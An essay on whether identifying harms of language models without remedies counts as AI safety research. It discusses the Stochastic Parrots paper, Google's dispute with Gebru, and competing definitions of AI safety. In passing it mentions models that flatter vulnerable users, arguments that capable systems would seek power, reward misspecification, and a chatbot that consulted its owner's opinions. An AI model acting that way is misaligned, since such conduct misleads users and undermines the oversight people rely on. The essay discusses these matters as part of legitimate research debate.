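# Whether identifying harms of language models without proposing remedies counts as AI safety research

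## The 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper and the question it raised

AI safety is research on keeping AI systems from doing harm. Researchers disagree about which harms it covers and which kinds of work belong to it, including whether research that identifies a harm without supplying a fix counts. A well-known example is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a critique of language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued that the models of the day harmed the environment, picked up prejudice from their training text, and wrote fluently enough to mislead people. They made many recommendations but did not build or test anything that would make a model less harmful.

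The paper had four authors. Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, shared first authorship with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's Ethical AI group until December 2020. Angelina McMillan-Major was Bender's colleague at Washington. The fourth author, listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", was Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-lead at Google. They presented the paper in March 2021 at the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, a computer science conference. The paper was already famous by then because Gebru's job at Google had ended in a dispute over the draft.

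### Language models and their size in 2021

A language model is a system trained to predict which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text or fill a gap in it. The idea goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon in the 1940s, and from the 1980s engineers used small language models as components of other software. For example, a speech recogniser would produce several candidate sentences and the language model would pick the most plausible. Those early models usually based their predictions on the five preceding words or fewer. The models that worried Bender and colleagues use a design called the transformer, which takes in far longer stretches of text, so their output can seem coherent over whole paragraphs. By 2021 people were using such models to summarise documents and answer questions, often after showing them only a few examples of the task.

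"Larger" meant two things, more training text and more parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and training consists of nudging them until the predictions improve. In the authors' table of recent models, Google's BERT has 340 million parameters and learned from 16 gigabytes of text. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes. Google's Switch-C, the newest and largest on the list, has 1.57 trillion parameters and 745 gigabytes. From BERT to Switch-C the parameter count grew about 4,600-fold and the text about 47-fold. (Some researchers were going the other way. The table also includes DistilBERT, a compressed BERT with 66 million parameters, and the authors grant that compressed models sometimes match or beat the original. Their reservation is that compression still depends on a great deal of data and processing.)

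The paper makes three main criticisms of this growth:

- **Environmental cost.** Training and running ever larger models consumes energy and money, and the people who suffer most from the environmental damage are the least likely to benefit from the models.
- **Social bias.** Text collected in bulk from the web over-represents dominant viewpoints, so models absorb stereotypes and abusive language from datasets too large for anyone to examine properly.
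- **Misleading fluency.** People tend to take well-formed machine text as meaningful, true or vouched for, although no person meant it and nobody answers for it.

The title comes from the third criticism. "Stochastic" means governed by probability, and a stochastic parrot is a system that strings together word patterns from its training data "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic Parrots" also objects that the time researchers spend raising scores with bigger models leaves less for other routes to language understanding, or for languages that lack huge collections of text.

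### What the authors recommended

Here, a diagnosis is research that identifies, measures or explains a harm, whether or not it says what to do about it. A remedy is anything proposed to reduce a harm, including a change in how people work, a rule, or a decision not to build something. A technical fix is a remedy that changes the model, its data or its software, and can be tested.

Bender and colleagues put most of their remedies in a section called "Paths Forward", where they generally advise researchers to plan before building. They first recommend considering a model's financial cost and environmental impact before settling on a line of work. They also recommend counting energy and computing efficiency when evaluating the result, because researchers have no reason to save energy or computation if they are judged only on accuracy.

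"Stochastic Parrots" makes its most definite recommendation about data, which is to budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much data as that budget can cover. This is meant to prevent "documentation debt", which builds up when a team assembles a dataset without recording what is in it and the dataset then becomes too big to document afterwards. The records should explain why the team chose the material, what uses the model suits, and who might be harmed by its errors or misuse. Taken literally, the recommendation limits the size of datasets. A laboratory wanting ten times the text would have to pay to document ten times the text, and it is hard to see how the largest web collections of 2021 could have met that condition.

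"Stochastic Parrots" also recommends two procedures from outside the study of language. In a pre-mortem, a team imagines before launch that its project has failed and works backwards to the likely causes, as businesses already did with new products. The paper recommends this to model builders partly because it makes a team consider alternatives to its current plan, and partly because researchers usually report average performance or hand-picked successes and seldom look at the worst case. Value sensitive design is a family of methods for finding out whom a technology will affect, including indirect stakeholders, who never use the system but live with its results. Designers work with these people and with direct users to learn what they value, using written scenarios, prompt cards or panels of people with relevant personal experience, and then try to build accordingly. The paper argues for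 doing this work early because evidence of harm is less likely to change researchers' course once they have committed themselves to an idea.

"Stochastic Parrots" also asks researchers to shift their effort from leaderboard scores towards understanding how models accomplish their tasks. Its conclusion calls for methods that are "effective without being endlessly data hungry".

Near the end of "Paths Forward", "Stochastic Parrots" considers an objection to its own argument. Larger language models had helped to improve automatic speech recognition, which provides captions for Deaf and hard-of-hearing people, and those people might lose out if the field backs away from ever larger models. The paper replies that there may be other ways to improve speech recognition, and that most of the world's languages will need them because the text to train a huge model does not exist. If large models do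 turn out to be necessary, it says, the field should treat them as a dual-use technology and look for ways to keep the benefit while limiting the harm. The paper raises watermarking and regulation only here, and only as questions. It asks whether developers could build models whose output carries a hidden mark, so that software could recognise it as synthetic, and whether policy could effectively regulate how people use the models. It cites earlier work on watermarking but does not develop the idea further.

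"Stochastic Parrots" does offer remedies, though a commenter on Hacker News, an online forum popular with programmers, objected to publishing a paper that was "proposing zero solutions" to familiar problems. The paper reports no experiments and contains no tested technical fix. Besides watermarking, the closest it comes to one is a remark that further training on carefully chosen text could "perhaps" keep a model up to date with changing social attitudes.

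The paper's lack of a technical fix for bias is partly deliberate. Bender and colleagues doubt that technical means alone can certify a model as free of bias, because turning a contested idea such as "inappropriate" speech into an algorithm requires a developer to favour some people's judgement over others'. They put "safety" in quotation marks when they make this point. Their argument is a reason to distrust purely technical fixes, but it does not show that the alternatives work. Like the watermark, the paper's preferred remedies were untested. It gives no evidence that pre-mortems or value sensitive design had reduced harm from any language model, and no estimate of what full documentation would cost.

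### Five kinds of remedy

Arguments about whether a paper "offers solutions" often go wrong because the two sides mean different things by the phrase. It helps to separate five possibilities, the last being that the paper offers none.

| Kind of remedy | What the paper contains | How far the authors take it |
|---|---|---|
| Tested technical fix | Nothing tested; watermarking as a possibility | One question, with references |
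| Change of research practice | Costs first, efficiency in evaluation, curated and documented data, pre-mortems, value sensitive design | Most of the section, with named methods |
| Law or policy | Regulating the use of large models | One question |
| Not building | Backing off from ever larger models; no dataset beyond what a team can document | A clear preference, without a ban or a size limit |
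| None | Extraction of personal data from a model; fluent mistranslation | Described as risks, with no proposal aimed at them in particular |

The recommendations in "Stochastic Parrots" are nearly all about research practice. The "not building" row is the hardest to fill in, because the authors advocate backing off from larger models in one place but in their conclusion ask researchers to weigh the risks "while pursuing this research direction". They probably wanted whoever proposed the next, bigger model to bear the burden of proof. They use their strongest language about systems that convincingly imitate people, which they describe as a "bright line" in ethical AI development, but even there they ask developers to understand and model the effects beforehand rather than asking for a prohibition.

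The last row shows that a single paper can contain both a remedy and a diagnosis without one. On personal data, "Stochastic Parrots" reports that attackers can get a model to reproduce private details from its training text and that larger models are more vulnerable. It says that using only public documents does not fully solve the problem, but not what would. In the mistranslation case, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software rendered his Arabic "good morning" as a threat. The paper uses the case to show the harm a confident wrong translation can do, and again suggests no specific remedy. A rule that admitted only research with remedies would presumably have to admit these passages because the paper proposes a remedy elsewhere, or else judge papers paragraph by paragraph.

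Proposing a remedy can also take very little effort. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024), a study of what developers write about the risks of models they release, says that "mere awareness is not enough". It finds that much of the developers' advice to others who build on their models is vague, such as being familiar with the risks, telling users, or taking "appropriate" measures. More concrete suggestions, such as filtering a model's inputs or outputs, made up about 22 percent of the recommendations. All of this advice would count as a remedy under a loose definition, and a pre-mortem is much more specific than most of it. A requirement to "offer a remedy" therefore means little unless it states how specific the remedy must be and whether anyone must have tried it.

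### The dispute at Google

The demand for remedies arose before the paper was published. According to Simonite's *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021), Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, had encouraged Gebru to think about the possible downsides of large language models, one of which Google was then using in its search engine. In late November 2020, after the draft had been submitted to the conference, Google executive Megan Kacholia gave Gebru about a week to retract it or remove her name and those of several team members. Kacholia sent Gebru's manager a list of the paper's supposed flaws, with instructions to read it aloud but not hand it over. According to Gebru's recollection and her notes from the time, the criticisms were that the paper's treatment was "casual", that its picture of the technology was too bleak, and that Google had engineered its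 own uses of language models to avoid the problems described.

The two sides disagreed about procedure. Platformer printed Gebru's email to a group of colleagues and Dean's email to the research staff in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Gebru wrote that she had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers for comment and had told the company's public relations and policy staff about it before writing began. She said that in two months those staff had done nothing except ask her for updates. Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper one day before the deadline, when Google required two weeks, and that it had been approved and submitted before reviewers could respond. These accounts are compatible on most points, because Gebru could have told the policy staff about the paper early and reviewers could still have received the finished text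 late. Each writer emphasised the step that favoured their own side.

Gebru and Google also disagreed about how her employment ended. On December 1, Gebru told Kacholia that she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future work. Otherwise, she would leave once her team could manage without her. Kacholia refused, writing that the end of Gebru's employment "should happen faster than your email reflects" and citing her separate message to colleagues as conduct unfit for a manager. Dean told staff that Google accepted "her decision to resign", but Gebru said that Google had fired her. "I hadn't resigned," she wrote in a tweet reproduced in Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*, explaining that she had only asked for conditions and meant to respond after her vacation. Nobody disputes that Gebru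 set conditions or that Google chose the date. Google dismissed Mitchell the following February, alleging that she had copied confidential documents out of the company.

Dean's objection to the paper's content is the one that bears on what counts as AI safety research. In the email that Platformer published, he wrote that the paper "ignored too much relevant research". He said it discussed the environmental impact of large models but disregarded later work showing much greater efficiency, and raised concerns about bias without taking account of recent research on mitigating it. He went further in a longer public document. According to a sentence that a commenter copied from it onto Hacker News, a paper that highlights risks without pointing out methods to understand and mitigate them "misses the mark on helping with these problems".

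The request in the email is an ordinary one for a referee. A survey of a problem should mention any progress other researchers have made on it, because a reader who learns only of the harm will get a distorted picture. According to the sentence from the public document, any research about harm should come with something people can use. Authors could meet either standard by pointing to somebody else's fix, without inventing and testing their own. People who later cited the episode as a case of "criticism without solutions" were therefore asking for more than Google had.

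The published text cannot show whether the draft deserved the complaint, because some of its web references carry access dates in January 2021, so the authors were still revising it weeks after Gebru had left. MIT Technology Review (2020) obtained the draft from Bender, who asked the magazine not to publish it because the authors did not want such an early version in circulation. But the draft did contain remedies, according to a summary of VentureBeat's *AI ethics pioneer's exit from Google involved research into risks and inequality* (2020). The summary lists value sensitive design, work with affected communities, and better documentation of data, including two documentation schemes that Bender and Gebru had helped to devise. The final version cites research on efficient models and on tools for measuring energy use, which partly answers Dean's first example. His second example is stronger,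 because the published paper gives much more room to studies that measure bias than to techniques for reducing it.

*The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots*, a hostile critique from January 2021, faults the paper for lacking evidence "both pro and con". It nonetheless accepts that careless use of language models can do harm and that the public needs continual warning about the risks. On that view, a warning is worth publishing without a remedy, provided the evidence is balanced. Gebru's former team objected instead to Google's position. In a letter to management, which Fortune (2020) quoted on December 16, they wrote that research like theirs "must be able to contest the company's short-term interests". Their worry was presumably that a company that can withhold a paper until it includes enough good news about mitigation can delay any finding it dislikes. Dean's standard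 could be reasonable for a journal but still risky when a company applies it to research on its own product.

### Two research communities and two grounds for exclusion

This dispute was not about the term "AI safety". Gebru's group was called Ethical AI, the paper appeared at a conference on fairness, and its authors did not call it safety research. They belonged to the AI ethics community, which focused on present harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and decisions nobody is accountable for. Much of the work called AI safety was about other problems, above all the possibility that people could lose control of far more capable future systems.

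The literature of the time reflects the division. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), a paper about researchers who exaggerate the failures of language systems, ends with a list of further reading. It includes the work of Bender and colleagues among discussions of hype, and separately lists an introduction to AI risk and alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) under the longer term. In 2025 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini described two coalitions, one worried about "AI Doom" and the other about more familiar harms, which fought each other although both feared what AI might do. He thought the first worry mostly extended the second by one step, and he wanted the two to cooperate. The quarrel was real, though many people on both sides would reject his description of it.

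People who say that the "Stochastic Parrots" paper is not AI safety research can object that it offers no remedy, or that the harms it studies are not catastrophic, in the sense of threatening human survival or anything on a comparable scale. These objections are often conflated, but they are independent. A team that develops and tests a method to stop a model from associating doctors with men has a remedy for a harm that is not catastrophic. Another team might show that a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, which could be catastrophic, and have no idea how to prevent it. Anyone who counts that second result as safety research cannot also hold, as a general rule, that safety research must offer a remedy.

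"Stochastic Parrots" offers a remedy if changes in research practice count as one, but not if only a tested technical fix does. The objection about the scale of the harm is harder for it to meet. The paper describes "extreme harms" from machines that imitate people, and its examples include extremist recruitment, the violence that may follow from it, and wrongful arrest. These are grave for the people concerned, but none of them is a catastrophe in the sense just given, and the paper doesn't argue otherwise. Dean complained only about the lack of remedies. A critic who objects that the harms fall short of catastrophe would have no reason to change their mind if Bender and colleagues had built a watermark, tested it on GPT-3 and found that it worked.

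## The view that finding harms is itself safety research

The case for counting finding harms as safety research starts from the fact that somebody must find a harm before anybody can reduce it. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a definition of the field that includes finding harms of any size. They don't directly discuss whether safety research must propose remedies, so part of the case has to come from elsewhere, mainly from how engineers, epidemiologists and security researchers divide up their work.

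Calls to broaden AI safety research go back to at least July 2023, when the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, published a short article in *Science* titled *AI safety on whose terms?* Lazar and Nelson (2023) observed that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current systems. They called the field's technical agenda inadequate and argued for a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) quotes the article's main claim, that making AI safe includes "understanding and mitigating risks" to human rights, social justice and democracy. In November 2023 Lazar helped to organise a two-day meeting at Stanford between safety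 researchers and researchers who work on fairness and accountability, described in Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). Lazar and Nelson objected to the narrow range of harms and methods, though, and a person could agree with them and still want every paper to propose a remedy.

### Three definitions of AI safety

Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety research as research "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment", whatever the size of the harm or the method used. They call this the Safety Conception and expect most safety researchers to accept it if asked. But they argue that, in AI safety, the concept people believe they are using differs from the one that governs how they classify actual cases. Wikipedia's article, for example, defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds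 that it is particularly concerned with existential risks.

They find two narrower definitions in use. The Catastrophic Conception ties the field to catastrophic or existential harm, usually from future systems. The Engineering Conception ties it to the methods of safety engineering, the discipline that tries to reduce harm from aircraft, power stations and other engineered systems. The reference to methods is essential because, if AI safety resembled safety engineering only in wanting to prevent harm, the Engineering Conception would be the same as the Safety Conception.

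| Definition | Research counts if it... | Examples of work left out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Conception | aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI | Designing AI to enable new forms of political representation |
| Catastrophic Conception | aims to prevent catastrophic harm, mainly from future systems | Bias, privacy, energy use |
| Engineering Conception | applies the methods of safety engineering to AI | Philosophical arguments about power-seeking machines, licensing rules for large models |

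None of these definitions requires a remedy. An argument that very capable systems would seek power counts as safety research under the Catastrophic Conception even if its author has no idea how to stop them, and so do experiments that only demonstrate misaligned behaviour in a model. Under the Engineering Conception, Harding and Kirk-Giannini classify research on badly specified rewards, where a system learns to pursue a score that does not match what its designers wanted, as identifying and analysing hazards. A critic who thinks safety research must offer a remedy therefore has to add that requirement to their definition.

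Harding and Kirk-Giannini also survey the research that their definition covers, and much of it is diagnosis. They include taxonomies, which sort possible harms into kinds so that others can look for them in real systems. They describe one by Weidinger and colleagues that lists representational harms (such as stereotyping), toxic output, misinformation, loss of privacy, over-reliance on models, economic harm and environmental harm. They also include model evaluation, which measures what a system can do and how it behaves. An evaluator might test whether a language model will write hate speech or explain how to make a dangerous chemical, or might assess the energy used to train it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call understanding a system's behaviour a "prerequisite" to preventing harm from it. They separately discuss methods of prevention, such as filtering training data and watermarking output.

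Published research seems to follow a similar division. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* describes a review of AI safety papers in which roughly two-thirds proposed or tested ways of mitigating a risk. The reviewers call the remaining third "scaffolding familiar to any mature safety discipline". Some of those papers may offer theory or terminology rather than diagnosis, but requiring every paper to propose a remedy would exclude a good part of the existing literature.

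### Choosing a definition by its usefulness

Using a method that philosophers call conceptual engineering, Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have, rather than how people use the phrase. They think the answer matters because a field's boundaries influence what its members read, whom they work with, who gets funding and which experts governments consult. They judge each definition by whether it explains what the field's central research has in common and whether adopting it would help reduce harm.

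For the test of explanation, Harding and Kirk-Giannini start from the variety of work that everybody already calls AI safety, which includes both philosophical arguments about whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power and software that detects unusual inputs. This work shares the aim of preventing harm. The Catastrophic Conception explains the variety less well because much of the field's technical work has no special connection to catastrophe. Methods for training a model on human preferences, or for inspecting its internal computations, apply to small and large harms alike. They add that a language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because its training text contained such material. A boundary between those two harms would separate problems with a common cause. The Engineering Conception fails because it leaves out the philosophical work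 on power-seeking that helped to found the field.

This part of the argument is fairly strong. A defender of the Catastrophic Conception can reply that research on present models counts when it helps to prevent a later catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that this claim needs the extra premise that lessons from today's systems will carry over to future ones. On the defender's view, two teams could run the same experiments, and only the team that wrote a paragraph about future systems would be doing safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini regard this as gatekeeping, because mostly people who already accept the Catastrophic Conception will write that paragraph.

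To test how well each definition serves harm reduction, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each organised around one definition. Under the Safety Conception, people choose projects by how much harm each is expected to prevent, and governments consult whoever knows how to prevent it. The other two communities automatically give low priority to some useful work, either because the harm is too small or because the method is not engineering. They also worry that companies could use a definition confined to future catastrophe to talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. They recommend that AI laboratories stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. In reply to the objection that work on catastrophe would suffer, they say it would lose only its automatic priority, and that a community that judges projects on merit will still put it first if it prevents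 the most harm.

Their preferred community wins almost by definition, because they describe it as the one that puts its effort where it will prevent the most harm. The argument depends on real funders and laboratories behaving this way if they adopted the broader label, but they offer no evidence for this. People who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is have no agreed scale for comparing it with a wrongful arrest, so "on merit" may just mean according to whoever controls the budget. Specialisation can also be efficient, and a hospital's having a cancer department doesn't imply that broken legs are unimportant. The test gives some reason not to exclude diagnoses of present harms, but it doesn't establish that one undivided field would reduce harm most.

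### The first step in safety engineering

Safety engineering gives a more direct argument for counting diagnosis as safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe it as three activities. Hazard identification finds cases in which using a system leads to unwanted outcomes, risk analysis estimates how likely each hazard is to occur, and risk management suggests ways to reduce the total risk. For example, an inspector who discovers that solvent vapour can escape into a factory workroom has identified a hazard. Measuring how much of it workers breathe, and working out what that dose does to them, is risk analysis. Installing ventilation or changing to another solvent is risk management, which nobody would consider if they thought the air was clean.

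The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, also treats finding hazards as safety work. Its *Hazard Identification and Assessment* lists the failure to recognise hazards, including ones that people "could have anticipated", among the root causes of workplace injury, and calls finding them a critical element of any effective safety programme. OSHA covers hazard control in separate guidance. It notes that finding some hazards is specialist work, because gases and vapours may be invisible, often have no smell, and may cause no immediate symptoms. It also tells employers to investigate near misses, in which nobody was harmed. If an inspector's report counts as safety work, it does so even before anyone has fixed the hazards it describes.

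*Solutions for frontier AI safety* divides the field much as these engineers do, describing it as "identifying, evaluating and mitigating harms arising from AI systems". It also notes that no standards body or international organisation has yet adopted a shared formal definition of the field.

However, OSHA calls identification only one element of a safety programme. A company that compiled excellent lists of hazards but never acted on them would not have a safety programme. The guidance is written for employers who must control every serious hazard they recognise. OSHA advises inspectors to keep records so that someone can later check the corrections, and to fix simple hazards, such as tripping hazards, on the spot. So the engineering sequence supports diagnosis as one person's contribution to a joint effort. It gives less support to a diagnosis that nobody will act on, and it suggests that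 a researcher who could easily fix a problem should do so.

### Epidemiology and security research

Medicine has long made useful diagnoses without having a cure. In 1950 the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared lung cancer patients in London hospitals with other patients and found that the cancer patients were more likely to have been heavy smokers. They did not know which substance in the smoke caused the cancer, and they had no treatment to offer. Their study would still have been public health research if nobody had ever learned to treat the disease.

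The comparison with language models is weaker than it looks, because the smoking study implied its own remedy, which was to stop smoking. A job applicant screened out by a biased model may not know that a model was involved and can't simply choose to avoid it. Epidemiologists also have to show that a suspected cause is associated with more disease, usually by comparing groups of people. Bender and colleagues collected other researchers' findings and reasoned about what larger models would probably do, without making such a comparison. Their paper is closer to a warning about an untested chemical than to the smoking study. Such a warning can still be hazard identification, but it lacks the authority of a study that measured deaths.

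Even a well-supported diagnosis can be ignored. Tobacco companies disputed the evidence for decades, and American cigarette packets carried no health warning until 1966. Doll and Hill's work is still part of public health, but the delay shows that a finding gives little protection when the people able to act on it profit from doing nothing.

Computer security is closer to the case of language models. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program commonly reports it to the maker, allows a fixed period for repairs, often 90 days, and then publishes. The researcher gets the credit, and sometimes a payment, without having to write the patch, partly because outsiders usually lack the access to write one. Similarly, a university team can show that a company's language model reveals private information but cannot retrain it, so requiring safety research to include a tested technical fix would reserve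 much of the field for the companies that own the models. "Stochastic Parrots" relied on a finding of this kind when it warned that models can leak personal data, citing a 2020 study whose first author was Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher.

Security reporting works because a program has an owner, who can repair the flaw and whose customers will complain if it stays open. The finder can then check the repair. The over-representation of dominant viewpoints in web text has no single owner and no line of code to correct. Disclosure deadlines also work because attackers will use the flaw once it becomes public, and no comparable threat pushes anyone to correct a stereotype quickly. For a few hazards, publishing without a remedy could do harm. For example, a detailed demonstration that a model can help make a pathogen might serve as instructions for making one. This is a reason to restrict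 how researchers report such a finding, but hardly a reason to deny that it is safety research.

Both comparisons therefore support the claim that finding harms is part of the work of a field that protects people. They don't extend to what happens after a harm is found, because no employer, health authority or software company has a duty to respond when the harm comes from a language model.

### Carlini's talk on the harms of language models

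Carlini discussed who should respond in an October 2025 keynote to about a thousand people at a conference of language model researchers in Montreal. He works at Anthropic, which builds language models and presents itself as focused on safety, and he told the audience that he would gain financially if the technology succeeded. In the written version, *Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, 2025), he says he hopes to inspire other researchers by describing many problems that deserve their effort.

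The harms he lists range from higher electricity bills to human extinction. He explains that data centres can raise electricity prices for their neighbours. Power is under 10 percent of the cost of building and running them, by most reports, so a company can pay well above the market rate without much effect on its budget, while households nearby have to match the price. On cyberattacks, he cites a test in which models try to find known flaws in about a thousand programs. The best model scored about 13 percent when the test came out. By the time of the talk, a newer one had reached 66 percent with thirty tries at each program, which is a fair way to score an attacker, who can easily tell when an attack has worked. He also discusses surveillance, job losses, models that flatter vulnerable users, and the possibility that a future system might act against people. He says he does not know how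 to research that last problem effectively.

Carlini repeats some concerns from "Stochastic Parrots", including the energy that large models demand and the resources they take away from other research. His example of the second is the Chinese company Baidu, where employees working on drug discovery had to give up their computer chips so that the company could build a chatbot. He proposes fixes for hardly any of the harms he lists and leaves that work to his listeners, telling them, "You made the problem, it's your job to fix it." A cryptographer at an earlier talk had protested that *his* field did not make the problem, and Carlini admits that he had no great answer.

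The talk is a survey rather than a study, so it is only an indirect example of diagnostic research. Carlini's own projects are better evidence because they include both diagnosis and remedy. He measures how well models can automate attacks, and he works on preventing people from getting around a model's safeguards. He doesn't say what counts as AI safety, but by his rough count about 10 percent of the conference's papers had something to do with it, or 20 percent if he was very generous. He asked for more work on "risks, harms, safety" without separating them. Anyone who calls his list a contribution to safety can't exclude "Stochastic Parrots" merely because it lacks a technical fix, though they could point out that his list includes catastrophes and the 2021 paper does not.

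Carlini also gives an example of a flaw that mattered less than its finders expected. He spent most of a decade on adversarial examples, which are images changed very slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. In his standard demonstration, a cat is labeled as guacamole. The flaw was real, and he does not regret the work, but he now says people did not have to worry much about this particular attack. Safety engineers estimate risks after identifying hazards because a real hazard may pose little risk.

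Researchers at Brown University who heard the talk objected to his appeal for cooperation between people who study present harms and people who study future ones. CNTR's *Imagining Dystopias* (2025) argues that he wrongly assumed the two groups have equal funding and support. It says that billionaires back research on existential risk, while government cuts fall hardest on the institutions that study social harm. The same imbalance is a problem for the community Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine. Sharing a name would not give the two groups equal budgets, and the better-funded group might set the priorities for everyone.

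### Objections to the broad definition

Critics often complain that the Safety Conception lets in too much. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that plenty of research on AI has little to do with reducing harm, such as work on how technology could improve political representation. This shows that the definition excludes something, but critics usually worry about how much it still includes. Fearnley and Habli quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who remarked after the 2023 AI Safety Summit that governments had stretched "safety" to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". They also quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asked readers to imagine OSHA taking on workplace discrimination as well as physical injury. Fearnley and Habli warn that if everything is a safety issue, the word may stop being useful for deciding anything.

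Albergotti's comparison is a good argument for separate regulators but a weaker one about research, because the same study can belong to more than one field, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow. Traditional safety science deals with unacceptable risks to human health, property and the environment, so by that standard the environmental harm from language models is an ordinary safety concern. Fearnley and Habli class both systemic injustice and existential risk as later additions, so the older meaning of safety doesn't favour the people who study catastrophe. Extinction would obviously harm human health, so the new element is presumably how speculative and distant the risk is, along with worries about people losing control of their own future. Fearnley and Habli also see advantages in the expansion. When "safety" can mean many things, developers have to specify which harms they have considered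 and for whom they have reduced them.

Each side also accuses the other of making it easier for companies to mislead the public. Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear that a narrow definition lets a company discuss remote catastrophes and neglect present harms. Fearnley and Habli warn that when people don't distinguish safety from other good qualities, a company can pass off a general improvement in its model as progress on safety. Both could easily happen, so the risk of misuse doesn't show which definition is better.

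The words "aimed at" raise a more serious difficulty. Suppose two teams run the same experiment and find that a model associates doctors with men. One team wants to prevent discrimination, while the other is curious about how models represent grammar and gender. If an aim is what the researchers have in mind, only the first team has done safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini criticise the Catastrophic Conception for classifying identical experiments differently depending on how researchers frame them, but their own definition seems to do the same. It would also count a company's work as safety research if the company built something dangerous but sincerely believed it would make people safer.

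The definition works better if "aim" refers to what a project is set up to do, which readers can judge from its question, methods and proposed uses for its results, without guessing at private motives. For example, an inspector who works only for the wages still carries out a safety inspection. This reading is less simple, because people will disagree about borderline projects, and the curious team's paper might still fall outside the definition until somebody uses it.

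The definition may also leave out work that its supporters would want to include. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that questions about power and legitimacy are "not naturally posed in the language of harm reduction". They add that proposals for accountability are mainly about justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and that safety researchers generally assume an outcome is harmful and measurable. Research that disputes those assumptions often falls outside the field. Yet they list the private concentration of power among the topics that clearly belong to AI safety.

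One of Carlini's examples shows how both statements could be true. In 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions about Israel and the Palestinians. Its developers said this was unintended and that they had fixed it. A safety researcher could study whether such answers mislead people. Even accurate answers would raise a question about legitimacy, namely whether one person should be able to influence what millions of people read. Lazar and Nelson wanted AI safety to include social justice and democracy, so Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition is narrower on this point than their earlier proposal.

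### Applying the definition to the 2021 paper

"Stochastic Parrots" qualifies as safety research under the Safety Conception on the basis of its text, without any speculation about motives. The abstract includes the questions of what risks come with ever larger language models and "what paths are available for mitigating those risks". The recommendations section begins "In order to mitigate the risks" and ends with a call for researchers to put effort into reducing harm. The harms the paper describes, including environmental damage, stereotyping, misinformation and loss of privacy, also appear in the taxonomies that Harding and Kirk-Giannini count as safety research. The paper would qualify even without its recommendations, because those taxonomies don't need to contain any to count.

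In a March 2023 statement published by DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded, Gebru and her co-authors said that their 2021 paper had proposed remedies such as "provenance and watermarking systems". This description is generous, since the paper raised watermarking only as a question, but it fits the stated aim.

Some passages fit this view less well. Bender and colleagues ask whether it is fair that people in the Maldives, much of which may be under water by 2100, should bear the environmental harm of English language models when nobody builds comparable models for their language, Dhivehi. The flooding is a harm, and research that aims to reduce it is safety research. The complaint that one group bears the harm while another benefits is about justice, and it would remain even if the total harm were small. Bender and colleagues also doubt whether anyone can certify a model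 as unbiased, which calls into question whether researchers can measure the harm. By Harding and Kirk-Giannini's own account, such arguments may lie partly outside AI safety, although Bender and colleagues' paper as a whole lies within it.

The paper does not count as safety research under the Catastrophic Conception because the harms it describes are too small in scale. It is a borderline case under the Engineering Conception. It identifies hazards and recommends a structured exercise for anticipating failure, but it does not estimate how likely most of those hazards are and uses few methods that a safety engineer would recognise.

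## The view that safety research must offer a remedy or address catastrophe

People who would exclude "Stochastic Parrots" from AI safety may do so because it offers no tested fix or because the harms it describes are not catastrophic. The first objection rests on a view about what makes research useful, and the second on a view about which harms matter most or are easiest to neglect.

### Why research might have to offer a remedy

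Identifying a harm does not by itself reduce it. Suppose a study shows that a model ranks job applicants with foreign-sounding names lower than others. If the company selling the model ignores the study and employers never read it, the applicants are no better off. If the study had also included a tested fix, the company could at least no longer say that nothing can be done.

Research effort is also scarce. Few people can run experiments on large models, and documenting one more variety of a known bias takes time they could use to remove it. The first demonstration of a harm may change what researchers believe, but later ones mostly confirm what they already know. Dean's complaint that "Stochastic Parrots" described risks without methods for mitigating them has some merit if readers already knew about the risks.

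Probably the best of these arguments is about exaggeration. If journals, reporters and funders reward alarming findings, researchers have a reason to make their findings sound more alarming. Some researchers have overstated the failures of language systems, as *The Dangers of Underclaiming* argued in 2021. Having to build a fix limits exaggeration somewhat, because researchers can't show that a problem is gone without first saying exactly what it was and how to detect it.

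Some safety researchers are impatient with criticism they consider unconstructive. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2024) objects to a paper by Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres that traces the intellectual roots of the AI safety community to eugenics, among other things. Torres had said in a podcast that little remained to be done beyond "pointing the finger" at those responsible. Häggström replies that "defeatism will help nobody" and asks for "a more constructive approach", meaning that the AI ethics and AI safety communities should work together. He defines AI safety by its subject and does not require work in the field to offer a remedy. The paper he criticizes is also a history of ideas rather than a study of what language models do.

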